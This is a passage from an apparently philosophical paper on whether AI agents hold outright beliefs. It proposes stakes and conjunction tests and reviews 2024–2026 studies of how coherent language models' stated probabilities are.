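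A threshold that moves with the context is a more serious problem, because a Lockean could say that it rises above 0.95 when the possible loss is 99, and the two accounts would then agree about every row of the stakes table. But suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.95 that the office reopens on Monday, which has no bearing on the files. If high stakes raise a single threshold for all beliefs, the agent should lose this belief too, whereas on the preference account it should lose only the belief that matters to the choice. The conjunction case also helps, since any single threshold between 0.9025 and 0.95 lets the agent believe each conjunct without believing the conjunction. If every proposition has its own threshold, as Dorst allows, neither comparison can rule out the Lockean account.

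Finally, both sets of predictions depend on the agent's credences being coherent. With a threshold of 0.955, an agent with credences of 0.95 in p, 0.95 in q and 0.96 in their conjunction would believe the conjunction but neither p nor q. Weatherson's theorem would not apply to such an agent.

### Whether models' probabilities are coherent

Early evidence was discouraging. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both together, of either, and of one without the other, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. For example,

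Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) − Pr(A or B) = 0.

The models' sums departed from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged close to zero, and those with more added terms came out too high. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

One of the explanations Zhu and Griffiths discuss is that a judge consults a few mental samples and then moves the result towards 1/2. If the underlying credence is θ, the average report is

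(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β),

where N is the number of samples and β measures the pull towards 1/2. With N = 8 and β = 1, an agent would report a credence of 0.95 as 0.86 and a credence of 0.9025 as about 0.82. An investigator who multiplied 0.86 by 0.86 would expect 0.74 for the conjunction and conclude that the agent was incoherent, although its underlying credences fit together perfectly. The reports would also need a lower threshold than the credences do.

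More recent models do well on the simplest rule for conjunctions, that "p and q" cannot be more probable than p. On 50 items in English, *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violation rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Haiku's rate rose to 15% in Chinese. But this rule is too weak for the test. A model that gave two unrelated claims 0.95 each and their conjunction 0.94 would obey it, and a Lockean with a threshold of 0.92 would wrongly expect the model to believe the conjunction. The investigator should also ask for the probability of q given p, to check that the model treats the claims as independent.

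Good performance on a familiar example can be misleading too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. One task asks whether it is more probable that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording from a famous psychology experiment, and wrongly in all 500 with an edited version. It had probably learned the example and not the rule. The lottery and preface paradoxes are also well known, so a test of conjunction should not resemble them.

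In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used a stricter test based on two-step questions, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second given the first. They tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they used the probabilities the model stated, the average gap between the two sides was only 0.06, but this was because the stated probabilities were nearly always close to 1, and so were their products. When they measured confidence by how many of 16 answers agreed, the gap was about 0.26. In 31% of cases, the model was also less confident of the second step alone than of the whole question, which is impossible if its credences are coherent.

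The larger gap may not be a fault in the model's credences. As Matta and colleagues acknowledge, the agreement measure assumes that a model gives each answer as often as its credence in that answer would suggest. A model that always gives its best answer would break this assumption without being incoherent. The more useful lesson for the protocol is to avoid claims the model is practically certain about, because any model looks coherent on them.

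The axioms also require the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* with 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation would produce. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-token probabilities. The next-token probabilities for a statement and its negation were on the same side of 1/2 in 200 of 480 pairs, and in nearly all of these both were below 1/2. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1.

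Li and colleagues did not test conjunctions, but errors of this size would make the conjunction case unreliable. The credence that both claims are true is only 0.0175 below the threshold, and even Jev's average error is more than three times that gap. The results also suggest that stated probabilities are a better measure for the protocol than next-token probabilities.

The strongest models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models obey the law of total probability, which requires that the answer to a question not depend on how we break it down. Suppose a model gives a news source a 0.7 chance of being careful, and gives a claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is not. The model should then give the claim a probability of (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.78. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation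 and compared the model's direct answer with the calculated one.

The differences are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of c/(1 − c). On this scale, 0.9025 is about 0.22 below 0.92, so the two-claim case can tolerate roughly that much error.

| Model | Average gap in log-odds | Variation from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 |
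| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap is less than 2 percentage points, well within the tolerance. The comparison is only approximate because Potash used questions whose true probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the variation in the last column, but some models also had errors that persisted however he worded the question.

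Conjunctions were among the hardest items. When the target was a conjunction of linked claims and the evidence was verbal, the average gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Haiku tended to give the conjunction a higher probability than its breakdown implied, as people often do, but Gemini tended to give it a lower one. An investigator therefore cannot apply the same correction to every model.

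Other work confirms that linking propositions makes incoherence worse. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against their answers. Per dollar staked, this profit equals the smallest error we must allow in each probability for the whole set to be coherent. It ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding questions about two stocks together raised the profit for GPT-OSS-120B by about 0.0024. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could raise the profit tenfold. Repeating the questions helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same each time.

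When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same contrast with questions about future events. For almost every combination of the three models and the basic axioms tested, answers from separate conversations violated the axiom in over half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

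This creates a dilemma for the protocol, which relies on separate copies. A model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to fit, so coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of coherent credences. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models lack a persistent representation that separate conversations could share. But Potash also used separate conversations, and the best models were nearly coherent, perhaps because each prompt contained all the evidence or because the models were newer. Putting the logs and other evidence in the shared opening should therefore help. The role should also stay the same. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, it is not clear that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles.

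The protocol also requires the agent to have coherent conditional credences, because it tests what the agent would choose given p. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) studied a related ability, revising probabilities in response to evidence. It measured how far models departed from Bayes' rule, on which the new credence in a claim is the old credence in it given the evidence. Models followed the rule almost exactly when evidence was presented in some ways, but used a rule of thumb when it was presented in others. The rule of thumb often gave better results on later tasks, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities did not describe the world well to begin with. An agent that revises its credences incoherently, even with useful results, might make choices given p that its ordinary credences would not predict.

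The evidence supports running the stakes case on the strongest models now, since it needs only one credence that stays clearly above the Lockean threshold. The conjunction case is riskier because it requires checking each model's coherence on the same claims the test uses, and the version with ten claims leaves much more room for error.

### What the results would count against

Suppose the agent states flatly that the backup is complete when the possible loss is 4 but hedges when it is 99, while its stated probability stays at 0.95 and it still states the unrelated claim about the office without hedging. This would be strong evidence against describing the agent with a fixed-threshold Lockean account. A false log entry is equally bad in both cases, so a Lockean would have to explain the hedging by something other than belief, such as a general habit of sounding careful when a prompt mentions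 danger. That explanation is less likely because the agent doesn't hedge on the unrelated claim.

If the agent still makes the flat statement at a loss of 99, but refuses to delete the copy and is willing to delete it given p, the result counts against the preference account. It counts less strongly because a defender can say the agent no longer believes p and writes the entry only because a mistake there does little harm. That defence weakens if the agent also relies on p in other tasks in the same conversation. Ross and Schroeder would expect this pattern, since they think a believer can override the disposition to rely on p for one dangerous choice. A fixed-threshold Lockean would expect it too, so this result would not distinguish those two views.

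In the conjunction case, an agent might treat each of the ten claims as settled but not the whole list, even while considering all ten. The 2005 account says a coherent agent cannot do this. If the agent instead treats the whole list as settled with a credence of 0.60 in it, that counts against any Lockean account with a single threshold near 0.9. If the log entries, the other signs of belief and the choices follow no common pattern, neither account describes the agent well, and it might have credences but no outright beliefs.

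None of these results could refute either view as a norm. If an agent believes each of ten claims but not their conjunction, Foley would call its beliefs rational, while Stalnaker would say it has no intelligible ground for its doubt. Both can agree about what the agent does. Similarly, if an agent treats p as settled when it would be irrational to act on p, Fantl and McGrath can say its belief is unjustified. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models. If they are right, a model that breaks such a norm can be criticized as a person can, and the violation doesn't make the norm any less correct.
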